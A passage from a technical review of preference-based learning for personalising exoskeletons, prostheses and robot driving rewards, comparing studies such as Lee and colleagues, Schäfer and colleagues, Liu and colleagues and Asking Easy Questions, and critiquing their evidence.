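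Each person took part on two days, with a five-minute break every 20 minutes to prevent pressure sores. On the first day, they completed 15 trials with *ROIAL* (2020), a method that maps a wearer's preferences across a range of gaits instead of searching for the best one. On the second day, LineCoSpar continued from those answers for 15 trials with the more experienced person and 25 with the other. The operator ended each session when the gait seemed good enough.

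The two people's preferences looked similar after the first day but differed after the second. One person preferred a step of 11 cm at 74 steps per minute with the centre of mass shifted by half a centimetre, and the other preferred a step of 13 cm at 80 steps per minute with no shift. (The thesis gives the step lengths as 0.11 and 0.13 cm, evidently a misprint for metres.) These gaits cover about 14 and 17 cm per second.

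At the end, each person walked once more in their favourite gait without knowing that it was the learned one. Both rated it "good", the highest of four labels. This shows that people with paralysis can complete the procedure and end up with a gait they like. It does not show that learning improved the gait, because neither person also gave a blind rating to a standard gait or to the other person's favourite. Ratings are also less reliable than comparisons.

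Atalante's first clinical study enrolled ten people with complete motor paraplegia, according to Veeva's *assessment of the interest of the atalante device*, so it was possible to recruit volunteers with paralysis as well as able-bodied testers. That study tested the device's safety and function, not preference learning. *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (Li, 2026) describes the same two-person trial again, with no further participants.

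Other recent research on preferences has used different devices. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) tested ankle and elbow exoskeletons on nine healthy adults. The closest later study of people with impaired walking is *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization* (Choe and colleagues, 2026), which collected preferences from nine stroke survivors. The device helped push the foot down during a step, so participants were judging assistance with their own walk rather than a gait produced by a machine.

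## Can wearers who walk unaided find the assistance they prefer, and how fast?

Unlike Atalante, exoskeletons for people who can walk unaided can save their wearers energy, and most researchers have tuned these devices by measuring how much. They call this human-in-the-loop optimisation because the wearer's measured responses determine which settings the algorithm tries next. A newer alternative is to ask wearers what they prefer, which is appealing partly because it takes less time.

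### Why measuring energy is slow

Researchers usually estimate the energy cost of walking, or metabolic cost, from breathing, which takes several minutes to settle after a change in assistance. Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, describe a common way to save time. The person walks with each assistance profile for only two minutes, and the computer fits a curve to the readings:

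M(t) = M∞ + (M₀ − M∞) · e^(−t/τ)

M₀ is the metabolic cost at the start, τ sets how quickly the readings respond, and M∞ is the level at which they would settle. The computer uses M∞ as its estimate of the metabolic cost of walking with that profile.

An evolutionary algorithm then uses the estimates to search for a better profile. It tests a group of profiles, called a generation, and takes a weighted average of those with the lowest estimates. It then draws the next generation from around that average. For a profile with four parameters, such as the size and timing of the push, the usual protocol has four generations of eight profiles, which takes 64 minutes of walking at two minutes per profile. In an earlier ankle exoskeleton experiment cited by Welker and colleagues, the search converged within that time for nine of 11 people.

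Some protocols take much longer. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, people aged 65 and over went through four hours of training and optimisation, with a new profile every two minutes, before the final test.

The two-minute estimates are also imprecise. Welker and colleagues checked them with one person who walked on a powered ankle-foot prosthesis for ten minutes per profile, or five hours and 20 minutes in all. Estimates from the first two minutes typically differed from the readings in the last two by about 6%. In half of the generations, the profile with the lowest estimated energy use was not the one with the lowest reading, although the estimates always got two of the best three right.

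Wearers also become more efficient with practice. In one study that Schäfer and colleagues cite, people's energy use kept falling with training until they had walked with an exoskeleton for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. A profile tested late in a session may therefore do well partly because the wearer has had more practice.

The ankle exoskeleton experiment reduced the energy used in walking by 24% on average. Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, used Bayesian optimisation to search more efficiently. Their exosuit, a soft garment that assists the hips, reduced the energy used in walking by 17.4%, according to Harvard SEAS's *personalizing wearable devices*. Other researchers have replaced the breathing mask with wearable sensors, as in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in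 the real world*.

Elliott Rouse, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, objects to optimising exoskeletons for metabolic rate. In the university's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, he argues that people hardly notice changes in their own metabolic rate.

### Fifty choices, with help from earlier wearers

Rouse's group developed an alternative for a pair of powered ankle exoskeletons. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Ung Hee Lee and colleagues tune four parameters: the peak torque (turning force) at the ankle, the timing of that peak, and how the assistance builds up before the peak and fades after it.

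The method starts with data from an earlier study, in which wearers searched for their favourite combination of strength and timing on a touchscreen. An evolutionary algorithm creates variations on the profiles those wearers liked. A neural network trained on earlier wearers' preferences then ranks the variations, and the exoskeleton applies the top-ranked one. The new wearer compares it with the profile they chose last time and must pick one of the two. After each choice, the process repeats with new variations.

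The network in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a RankNet. It gives every profile a score and learns scores that make the earlier wearers' choices likely under the logistic choice model. Because the score comes from a neural network rather than a weighted sum, it can be highest at a medium torque.

The researchers' data record for the experiment lists 13 participants and a treadmill speed of 1.2 m/s, while the University of Michigan gives 14 participants and about 2.3 miles per hour (roughly 1.0 m/s). According to the data record, each person completed three trials. They had unlimited time for each choice but could make at most 50 choices, and their preferred profiles stabilised after 43 choices on average.

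The researchers then compared each final profile with ten random but plausible ones. Wearers preferred the final profile 88% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

This figure shows that the search found good profiles, but not how close they were to the best. The same 88% would result if the wearer never made a mistake and the final profile was better than 88% of random ones, or if the final profile was the best possible and the wearer gave the wrong answer 12% of the time.

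The comparison also does not separate the effect of the new wearer's answers from that of the network's earlier training. The profile the network ranked highest before the first answer should suit an average wearer fairly well, so it might also beat most random profiles. Lee and colleagues could have measured how much the wearer's answers added by including that profile in the final test.

### Tuning by hand in eleven minutes

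In Schäfer and colleagues' experiment, 11 people who had never walked with an exoskeleton tuned the four timings of their hip assistance themselves. They walked on a treadmill and stopped adjusting when they felt they had found their preferred profile.

Participants took 10.9 minutes on average to find the assistance they preferred, and never more than 16.2. They tried a median of 30.5 profiles (range 16 to 111) and spent an average of 18.7 seconds, or about 39 steps, on each. One profile was tried for only two seconds and another for more than two minutes, so participants could reject a bad profile at once and spend longer on a promising one, which an algorithm that tests every profile for a fixed time cannot do.

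The preferred timings differed between participants by up to 22.5% of a stride's duration. Participants agreed most on the third timing, which fell 44% of the way through the stride on average. Schäfer and colleagues suggest restricting this timing in future, or even fixing it so that wearers adjust only the other three.

With their chosen profiles, participants used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton with its assistance switched off. Individual reductions ranged from 12.2% to 21.6%. Carrying the device, which weighs about three kilograms, also takes energy, so Schäfer and colleagues estimate a smaller reduction of 13.1% compared with walking without it. That is in the middle of the range for earlier hip exoskeletons.

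Most of this saving probably did not come from fine tuning, since wearers could miss their ideal timing by quite a lot and still save about as much energy. The researchers also moved each timing earlier and later by 4% and 8% of the stride, one at a time, and found no significant change in energy use. For 14 of the 16 shifts, the saving was statistically equivalent to the preferred profile's, within five percentage points.

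Schäfer and colleagues think participants may have judged comfort as well as effort, or may have preferred profiles that still work when the timing is slightly off. Their measurements cannot confirm either explanation. They assessed the chosen profiles by energy use and a questionnaire, but did not run a blind test to see whether participants would choose the same profile again.

The questionnaire measured how much people felt in control of their own walking. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.80 with the assistance off to 0.49 with it on. Participants evidently felt that the machine was moving their legs even though they had chosen the assistance themselves.

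### What a learning algorithm could add

People who tune a device themselves may miss good profiles because they search too narrowly. Schäfer and colleagues' interface let participants change several timings at once, but in 97.5% of cases they changed only one. On average, each participant explored only about half of the range the group covered as a whole.

A wearer who changes one timing at a time can get stuck on a profile that isn't the one they would like best. Suppose a push starts at 10% of the stride and peaks at 20%, and the wearer would like the whole push to come a little later. If they delay only the peak, the push builds up too slowly. If they delay only the start, it builds up too abruptly. Both changes feel worse, so the wearer returns to the original profile, even though delaying both timings together would feel better. LineCoSpar can avoid this problem because it changes several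 settings at once.

An algorithm can also repeat a comparison without telling the wearer which profile is which. Welker and colleagues found that such a check can overturn a choice. They adjusted a powered prosthesis for two people in response to their comments as they walked. When both later walked with this version again without being told which it was, one said it "didn't feel good later". The other complained of too little push-off and preferred the push-off of the version tuned for low energy use.

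Another advantage is that data from earlier wearers can help a beginner find promising profiles. Someone tuning by hand has only the starting profile for guidance, so if that profile is poor and the wearer does not search far from it, the final choice may be poor too.

A wearer who tunes by hand and feels the push come too late can move it earlier straight away, whereas an algorithm that receives only "A" or "B" has to work out the direction from several answers. Participants in the study by Schäfer and colleagues tried fewer profiles than the number of choices Lee and colleagues needed, though the devices and parameters differed. At 18.7 seconds per new profile, 43 choices would take about 13 minutes, so the two approaches may take similar amounts of time.

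Neither group compared self-tuning with a learning algorithm on the same people and device, so their results cannot show which finds better profiles. Schäfer and colleagues recommend guiding wearers to search more systematically. CoSpar, the earlier method for Atalante, combines the two approaches by letting the algorithm choose the trials and the wearer suggest changes.

### Learning a hip profile from 12 comparisons

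Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, wanted a method that needs no data from earlier wearers. They reused the weighted sum of features and the method of estimating its weights from the driving studies, along with a software library that Bıyık and Sadigh helped to write. The six features are the peak torque, the time of the peak and the time taken to reach it for each of two pushes, one that moves the thigh backwards and one that moves it forwards.

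The computer generates 40 random profiles for a wearer, then chooses pairs from them. The researchers chose 40 after a pilot study, because with many more profiles some would feel the same. In each comparison, the wearer walks for 20 seconds with one profile, five seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other profile. Twelve comparisons therefore take nine minutes, plus the time to answer.

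Eight healthy people walked on a treadmill at 1.1 m/s. They first spent ten minutes getting used to a standard profile. By the end of the comparisons, the algorithm had learned a different profile for each person, and none matched the standard one.

To check the results, Ramella and colleagues compared each person's learned profile with altered versions of it, in random order. Most participants preferred the learned profile, but four of the eight did not consistently prefer it to versions with a different rise time, which is how long the torque takes to build up. The researchers conclude that people care less about rise time if the torque's peak has the right size and timing.

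That is plausible, because the alterations were large. They shifted the rise times by 7% of the stride, and the permitted range was only ten percentage points wide. If half of the participants did not reject such a change, the learned rise times are probably a poor guide to their preferences. The comparisons may still have identified good peak times and torques, but it is easier for a learned profile to be preferred over an altered one than over a good profile that suits most people.

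All eight learned profiles had an early peak in the backward push, at 10.9% of the stride on average, within an allowed range of 10% to 20%. The wearers may really prefer an early peak, but the reward was linear (a weighted sum), so it could not favour a value in the middle of the range. It would also have moved the peak towards 10% for a wearer who preferred 13%. Ramella and colleagues list the linear reward among the study's limitations.

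They also looked for a physical reason behind the choices. A motor delivers positive power when it pushes the leg in the direction it is already moving, and negative power when it pushes against the movement. For each profile, they calculated

power ratio = average negative power / average positive power

where the negative power counts without its minus sign. If the motor delivers 2 watts against the movement on average and 10 watts with it, the ratio is 0.2. The profiles that participants chose had lower ratios on average than the ones they rejected. This suggests that the exoskeleton's own sensors could rule out some bad profiles before anyone has to try them. The algorithm did not use the ratio, however, so the study does not show how many questions this would save.

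### Six parameters in 20 comparisons

Liu and colleagues also start without data from earlier wearers, but they replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. Their hip exoskeleton has six parameters, which set the timing and torque at three points of the assistance profile. They use the same probit model of answers as CoSpar. CoSpar ignores "no preference" answers, but Liu and colleagues count each one as a vote for both profiles, so the model estimates similar values for the two.

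To choose the next pair, the algorithm gives every candidate profile x an optimistic score:

score(x) = m(x) + √β · c(x)

Here m is a profile's estimated value, c is the standard deviation of that estimate, and β sets how much the algorithm favours uncertain profiles. The algorithm picks one profile with a larger β and the other with a smaller one, and the wearer compares the two. Suppose profile A has m = 1.0 and c = 0.1, and profile B has m = 0.8 and c = 0.4. With β = 2.5, B scores 1.43 and A 1.16, so the algorithm picks B to learn more about it. With β = 0.25, A scores 1.05 and B 1.00, so it picks A as the safer choice.

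With six parameters, the algorithm cannot score every possible profile, so it scores a sample. It draws most of the sample from a region around the profiles with the highest estimated values so far, and the rest from the whole permitted range in case the best profile lies elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues removed the focus on that region, the estimates were still fluctuating after 20 comparisons.

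Five healthy people who already knew the exoskeleton each went through the procedure twice at each of three treadmill speeds, from 0.6 to 1.4 m/s. A run took 20.6 minutes on average, including a final check in which the wearer compared the learned profile with random ones without being told that the learning had ended. Participants preferred the learned profile in 90.7% of these comparisons, which is consistent with 136 wins out of 150 if there were five comparisons after each of the 30 runs.

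This percentage is hard to compare with Lee and colleagues' 88%, because the devices, parameters and ranges of random profiles differ. But the new method reached a similar figure with fewer than half as many choices, while tuning six parameters instead of four. It also needs no data from earlier wearers, which matters for patients, whose preferences are hard to collect.

The learned profiles also reduced energy use. On the treadmill, it was 14.5 to 15.4% lower than with the assistance off, and 8.6 to 13.0% lower than without the exoskeleton. On an 800-metre outdoor route, it was only 4.5% lower than without the exoskeleton. Only two or three people took part in these tests. Outdoors, the exoskeleton estimated the wearer's speed from the duration of each stride and applied the profile learned for that speed on the treadmill, without any further learning.

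Some of the wrong answers probably came from profiles that felt alike, since participants were more likely to choose the random profile when it resembled the learned one. In the probit model, a wearer picks the better of two profiles only 53% of the time when it is better by a tenth of σ, the size of the random error in the wearer's judgement. Such a comparison takes as long as any other but gives the learning algorithm almost no information.

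Arens, Quirk and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit*, address this problem with the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a setting that a person can reliably feel. They report that their algorithm uses this difference to search more efficiently, and that it tuned two parameters in 12 comparisons. The exosuit supports the back during lifting, so needing fewer comparisons is especially useful because each trial means another lift. The method of Liu and colleagues does not use just-noticeable differences, though the two could be combined.

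Later in the year, several of the same researchers wrote a survey of the field, *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It still lists rapid optimisation from a limited number of trials as an open challenge.

### When the search moves away from a good profile

A search can also end with a worse profile than it started with. After trying to reduce energy use with powered prostheses, Welker and colleagues ran one experiment that optimised comfort instead, with a 26-year-old man born without part of one leg. The prosthesis's four parameters were its stiffness and three timings of the push-off.

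The man walked with each profile for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the previous one. Each generation had five profiles, which he tried in a sequence of 11 walks. This gave ten comparisons, enough to compare every pair. The algorithm turned his answers into scores and used them to choose the next generation.

At the end, the man could ask for three profiles in any order and as often as he liked. He ranked the search's starting profile first ("just right"), a generic profile second ("too springy") and the optimised profile last ("too passive").

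The algorithm may have contributed to this. It forms each new generation by averaging the best profiles from the current one and doesn't use information from earlier generations, so it has no way to recover a good profile after a few mistaken answers lead it away. LineCoSpar includes the best profile found so far in every line it searches, and Lee and colleagues keep the wearer's last choice in the next comparison. Either rule gives a good starting profile a better chance of being kept. Any method can also guard against losing a good starting profile by including it in the final test.

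The person and the device may matter just as much. Someone with an amputation cannot feel the ankle that the algorithm is adjusting and has to judge the prosthesis by the pressure on the remaining limb and the movement of the knee and hip. Optimising energy use did not help much in this study either, where the largest reduction across five kinds of controller was 3.5% compared with a generic profile. That is barely more than the measurement error of 2 to 3%, and several optimised profiles made walking take more energy. The comfort experiment had only one participant, so we cannot tell whether the algorithm, the short trials or the lack of feeling in the ankle was to blame.

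### Comments that rewrite the controller

All of these methods adjust a few numbers in a controller that engineers designed. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a large language model write and revise the whole control program. Despite the title, the language model itself does not change.

The model first writes a program from a description of the task and the hardware. A person then performs the task with the exoskeleton while sensors on the skin record muscle activity, and describes how the assistance felt. Based on the recordings and the comments, the model keeps the program, returns to an earlier one or revises it before the next trial. The stated aim is to reduce muscle activity, and the comments help identify what went wrong.

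A comment can be far more informative than a choice between A and B. If the wearer reports that the exoskeleton resists when he lowers his arm, the comment identifies which part of the movement to change. The model can also change the logic the program uses, for example, to detect that the arm has started to go down. Adjusting torque and timing could not change that logic.

Ma and colleagues tested this on one person, a healthy 20-year-old man, with an elbow exoskeleton. He curled a dumbbell, lifted a box onto a table and carried a heavy bag of water. Five language models each wrote a program for each task. He could not finish the task with four of these 15 programs. After one round of feedback, he could finish it with all 15, but he was fully satisfied with only two and highly dissatisfied with six. One of those two had already been satisfactory before the feedback, and the model had left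 it unchanged.

In one case, the revision made the assistance more comfortable but less effective. The first program from a model called 6-astra lifted the man's arm abruptly during the dumbbell curls and made it hard to lower. The model weakened the assistance and changed when it started and stopped, and the man was then satisfied. But the exoskeleton then reduced activity in the muscle at the back of his upper arm by 20.6% compared with not wearing it, down from 39.2% with the first program.

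The experiment shows that a language model can turn comments into working changes to an exoskeleton's controller. The programs mostly had basic faults that anyone would have complained about, so the experiment does not show that the model learns one person's preferences. Nobody has yet reported using the method for walking, where a faulty program could make the wearer fall.

The table compares the preference studies with the usual energy-based protocol. Welker and colleagues used that protocol to tune the prosthesis's four parameters for two people.

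| Study | Device and people | What the search adjusted | Trials or answers | Time | Result of the final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welker and colleagues, energy | Ankle-foot prosthesis, 2 | Four parameters | 32 profiles | 64 minutes of walking | Energy use 0.5% and 5.2% higher than with a generic profile |
| Lee and colleagues | Ankle exoskeletons, 13 | Four parameters | Up to 50 choices, stable after 43 on average | Set by the wearer | Preferred to random profiles 88% of the time |
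| Schäfer and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton, 11 | Four timings, by hand | Median of 30.5 profiles | 10.9 minutes on average | Energy use 16.6% lower than with assistance off; no blind test of preference |
| Ramella and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton, 8 | Six parameters | 12 choices | 9 minutes plus answers | Mostly preferred to altered versions, but not for rise times in four people |
| Liu and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton, 5 | Six parameters | 20 choices | 20.6 minutes, including the check | Preferred to random profiles 90.7% of the time |
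| Welker and colleagues, comfort | Ankle-foot prosthesis, 1 | Four parameters | Ten comparisons per generation | 23 seconds per walk | Ranked below the starting and generic profiles |
| Ma and colleagues | Elbow exoskeleton, 1 | The control program | One round of comments | One trial per version | Fully satisfied with two of 15 programs, highly dissatisfied with six |

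## Can a preference be written as a simple formula, and can people answer the questions?

An answer that does not fit the learner's formula may be a mistake, perhaps because the two drives looked alike. It may also be correct, if the formula leaves out something the person cares about. The learner treats both cases as random error.

### A preference for a middle speed

A weighted sum cannot favour a middle speed or a middle step length. Suppose a passenger likes to travel at 25 m/s and dislikes both 20 and 30 m/s. A positive weight on speed makes 30 m/s the best of the three, a negative weight makes 20 m/s the best, and a weight of zero makes them all equal.

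The passenger now truthfully chooses 25 over 20, and then 25 over 30. Under the logistic formula, the probability of this pair of answers is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−5w)) × 1 / (1 + e^(5w))

This is highest at w = 0, where it equals 0.25. The learner's estimate therefore moves towards w = 0, which would mean that the passenger does not care about speed, and more answers of the same kind make the estimate more certain. At w = 0, the learner gives each answer a probability of 50%, as if the passenger were choosing at random, although the passenger has been perfectly consistent.

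Designers usually avoid this by building a target into the feature. In the driving simulator used for *Asking Easy Questions*, the speed feature is the average of (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed and 1 is the designer's target. The learner can estimate how much a passenger minds departures from that speed, but not whether the passenger prefers a different one.

A designer who does not know the target could use both v and v² as features. The sum w₁v + w₂v² peaks at −w₁/(2w₂) if w₂ is negative, so the learner can find the peak from the answers. But doing the same for four features, including the product of every pair, raises the number of weights from four to 14, so the learner needs more answers. Such a smooth curve would also fit a sudden limit poorly, such as the sickness threshold that Mo and colleagues' planner did not stay within.

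### Letting the reward take any smooth shape

Bıyık and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, so the reward can be any smooth function of the features. They first compared the two approaches in simulated driving and ball tossing, with simulated users. When a user's true reward was a quadratic function, the Gaussian process learned it better, and the weighted sum's accuracy varied widely between runs. When the true reward was itself a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, but the Gaussian process could reach the same accuracy.

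Ten people then taught a real robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations, and it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three learners, plus five random questions to test the learners' predictions. At the end, the robot played the shot that each learner rated highest.

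| Model of the reward | How the learner chose questions | Test answers predicted | Average rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | By expected information | 74% | 6.9 |
| Weighted sum | By expected information | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | At random | 62% | 5.1 |

There were only 50 test answers, so the gap between 74% and 62% is about six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest near a corner of the permitted range, so the learner that used one could satisfy only people whose favourite target was near the edge. The task suits the Gaussian process because several targets lie in the middle. It therefore shows how much the wrong formula can hurt performance, but not how often drivers or exoskeleton wearers have preferences that peak in the middle.

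The Gaussian process is flexible, but it requires more data and computation than a linear function. Because it can curve in any direction, it needs answers from more of the feature space, and that space grows with every feature. Bıyık and colleagues therefore assume a small number of features, which the designer still has to choose.

A Gaussian process is also harder to interpret than a weighted sum. The weighted sum has one number per feature, which an engineer can check and a passenger could correct, whereas the Gaussian process gives a surface that is easy to plot for two features but not for six.

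### A feature learned from the answers

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept the weighted sum but let a neural network supply one extra feature:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅ · N(x)

The four φs are hand-written features like those in the earlier simulator studies. N is a small neural network whose inputs x are the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. Training adjusts the network and the weights so that the formula gives a higher reward to the drive the person chose.

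Fifteen people with driving licences each answered 100 questions generated from their earlier answers. The researchers used 70 of these to train the network and 30 to select the best versions of it. Everyone then answered the same 75 test questions. The extra feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The improvement tended to be small for people whose answers the hand-written features already predicted well, and the one person with no improvement was the person whose answers those features predicted best.

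These gains show that some of the apparent errors came from the formula, because a new feature could not have predicted random slips on fresh questions.

With the hand-written features alone, the best drives for the 15 people were almost identical, except for one person who had often chosen drives in reverse. With the learned feature, the drives differed, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions. Hand-written features may therefore explain some of the similarity between drivers in the earlier simulator studies. But Katz and colleagues judged the variety of the drives by eye and did not ask participants whether they preferred their own drive to someone else's. Training also starts from random values, which could account for some of the variety.

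The method needs far more answers than most passengers would give. It is also not yet online learning, because the network learned only after the person had finished answering. Katz and colleagues suggest alternating between questions and training in future.

The network is also hard to interpret. Because it has four inputs, the researchers could inspect it only by holding some fixed and varying the others. For one participant, the feature was highest when the car drove straight ahead, just to the left of the other vehicle. Its value was the same in front of that vehicle as behind it, because the network received the distance between the cars but not which was ahead. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature showed that this person preferred to be in front.

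For some people, the learned feature favoured turning right, and the hand-written heading feature had enough weight to cancel this out. An engineer who read only the four ordinary weights would conclude that these people cared a lot about driving straight, when part of the heading weight was only offsetting the network's learned feature.

### Features that rise and fall together

Features that tend to change together can mislead a learner even if the formula contains everything that matters. Suppose that in every question the faster drive also follows the car in front more closely, and the passenger always picks the slower one. These choices fit a dislike of speed, a dislike of short gaps or a mixture of both. All three explanations predict answers to further questions of this kind equally well, but on an empty motorway the first would slow the car and the second would not.

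*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that predicts new answers well but leads to poor behaviour when a machine optimises it. Good predictions on test questions, like those in the study by Katz and colleagues, therefore do not guarantee a good drive. The planner searches for the drive with the highest reward, and that drive may combine the features in a way that no question did.

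Wrong weights do no harm if they produce the same driving as the true weights in every scene, so it helps to check the driving itself. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* did this in the same simulator with 40 simulated users and 200 estimates of each user's weights. It compared the quality of the drives in one training scene and five new scenes, which differed in where the other car started. The error in the weights predicted the quality of the drives in new scenes poorly, with a correlation of 0.28. A much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.92, was how much worse the drive in the training scene was than the one produced by the user's true weights, as judged by those true weights.

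Even this check fails if the new situation involves different features. In a second task, a robot crossed a building where users had marked areas as desirable or undesirable. Performance on one route did not predict performance on another, because a route gives no information about areas it does not pass through.

*CRED* addresses the cause of the problem by letting the learner choose the surroundings as well as the two movements. The same path can cross different terrain in different surroundings, which changes its features. In the driving example, the learner could show a fast drive on an empty road, where high speed no longer comes with a short gap.

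### Questions nobody can answer

Even with the right formula, a learner needs questions that people can answer. Volume removal, the rule the early driving studies used to choose questions, can favour ones that nobody can answer.

The rule selects the question for which the smaller of the two answers' average losses of probability is largest. In the logistic formula, the probabilities of "A" and "B" add up to one, so the two average losses do too, and the smaller can never exceed one half. Two identical drives reach this maximum because every set of weights gives even odds. But either answer then halves the probability of every set of weights, so rescaling restores the original distribution and the answer adds no information.

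*Asking Easy Questions* proves that a pair of identical drives is always an optimal choice under this rule. The rule had worked in practice because its search usually stopped at other, more useful questions. The shortcut formula of Bıyık and Sadigh avoids this problem because it gives both answers to identical drives a value of 1, so neither removes anything. Pairs of similar options also cause problems. To learn how fast a robot should move, between 0 and 10 m/s, the rule might select a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s.

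The paper's alternative is to maximise information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two possible answers, it is 1 when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The next term is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible weights. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person finds obvious.

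When the drives are identical, both terms equal 1 and the gain is zero. The table compares this question with two others for the hypothetical speed-lover, whose weights for speed and smoothness are (0.8, 0.2), and the smoothness-lover, whose weights are (0.2, 0.8). The two people are equally likely at the start.

| Difference between the drives (speed, smoothness) | Chance that the speed-lover says "A" | Chance that the smoothness-lover says "A" | Volume removed | Information gain |
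|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| (1, −1) | 65% | 35% | 50% | 0.06 bits |
| (5, −5) | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal scores all three questions the same. Information gain scores the pair with the largest contrast much higher than the others, and that pair is also the easiest to answer. Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal, and choosing one question at a time comes with a similar guarantee.

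The researchers tested both rules with 15 people in the driving and ball-tossing simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the two simulations, they also said significantly less often that they could not tell the options apart, and at the end they significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

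Before judging the drives, the participants were asked to rank the features in plain language, to encourage them to be consistent. This probably led them to judge the drives by the features in the formula, which a passenger who hadn't ranked them might not do.

Information gain is also only as good as the choice model used to compute it, a limitation that *Asking Easy Questions* acknowledges. In that model, a question is easy if the two rewards are far apart, whether or not the person can see the difference, such as slightly harder braking viewed from above.

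In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how well people can compare two behaviors, separately from which they prefer. Five people watched a reference video of a simulated four-legged robot and judged which of two other videos came closer to it in body height and tilt. When the two were about equally close, people answered "can't decide" in around 60% of cases. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and always once the difference was large enough. Forcing an answer would have turned many of the undecided cases into guesses.

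An "about equal" option lets people avoid guessing when they can't tell two choices apart. *Asking Easy Questions* models this option with δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive, which is related to the just-noticeable differences used in exoskeleton tuning. With δ = 1, a person who sees two identical drives says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each drive 27% of the time. In simulations, the option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. It still helped when the learner had to estimate δ for each user.

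### Asking for the reason

People can also say why they prefer a drive. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added what they call a feature query to each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They assume that the probability of naming feature f is

P(f) ∝ exp(β · w_f · |φ_f(A) − φ_f(B)|)

People are therefore most likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot between the drives. The constant β measures how reliably they identify it.

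A person's reason for a choice can show which feature they value when two features change together. Suppose drive A is both faster and smoother than drive B, by one unit each. A speed-lover and a smoothness-lover would both choose A with a probability of 73%, so the choice does not distinguish them. But with β = 1, the speed-lover gives speed as the reason 65% of the time, and the smoothness-lover only 35%. Hearing "speed" therefore raises the probability that the person is a speed-lover from 50% to 65%.

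In a small pilot study, people also compared drives more reliably when they had to give a reason. The estimated consistency constant for comparisons was 1.6 without feature queries and 5.65 with them. If two drives differ in reward by 0.5, these values correspond to choosing the better one about 69% and 94% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of questions, because the method selects pairs of drives that differ in only a few features.

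Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then took part in a driving simulator study. The reward function had seven features, including lane position, speed and a preference for the right lane. Each participant answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 comparisons with feature queries, and the learner derived a separate reward function from each set. In ten new traffic situations, participants compared the best drive under each reward function and chose the drive based on feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated these drives significantly higher for how well they matched what the participants wanted, how much the participants would like to ride in the car, and how well the car balanced safety and efficiency.

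Participants judged the driving that resulted from their own answers, which few studies in this area have asked them to do. But although each method used the same number of questions, 20 comparisons with reasons contain up to 40 answers, so the effort was not equal. Ordinary comparisons might have done as well if participants had spent as much time on them. Participants did not seem to mind the extra work, and rated the usefulness of feature queries at 5.8 out of 7.

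Feature queries need features that people understand. People could not give the output of the neural network in the study by Katz and colleagues as their reason for choosing a drive, so a formula that fits people's preferences better can make it harder for them to explain their answers.

More recent methods try to connect reasons with learned features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) accepts a reason in ordinary language. It splits the learned description of each movement into parts related and unrelated to the reason, then trains the related part to explain the choice by itself. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects reason labels along with comparisons and trains its model to predict both.

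In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot tell the person which feature to focus on. They argue that people cannot attend to every feature at once, so the learner should not assume that an answer reflects all of them. If the robot asks someone to focus on its distance from a person, the learner updates only the weight on that distance.

Twelve people tested this with a simulated robot arm that carried coffee. The instructions significantly improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations where only one feature needed clarification, performance with instructions rose at first and then fell, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. The researchers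 had told participants the robot's goals, so the study measured how well people can convey a given preference, not whether they know their own.

### What simulated users hide

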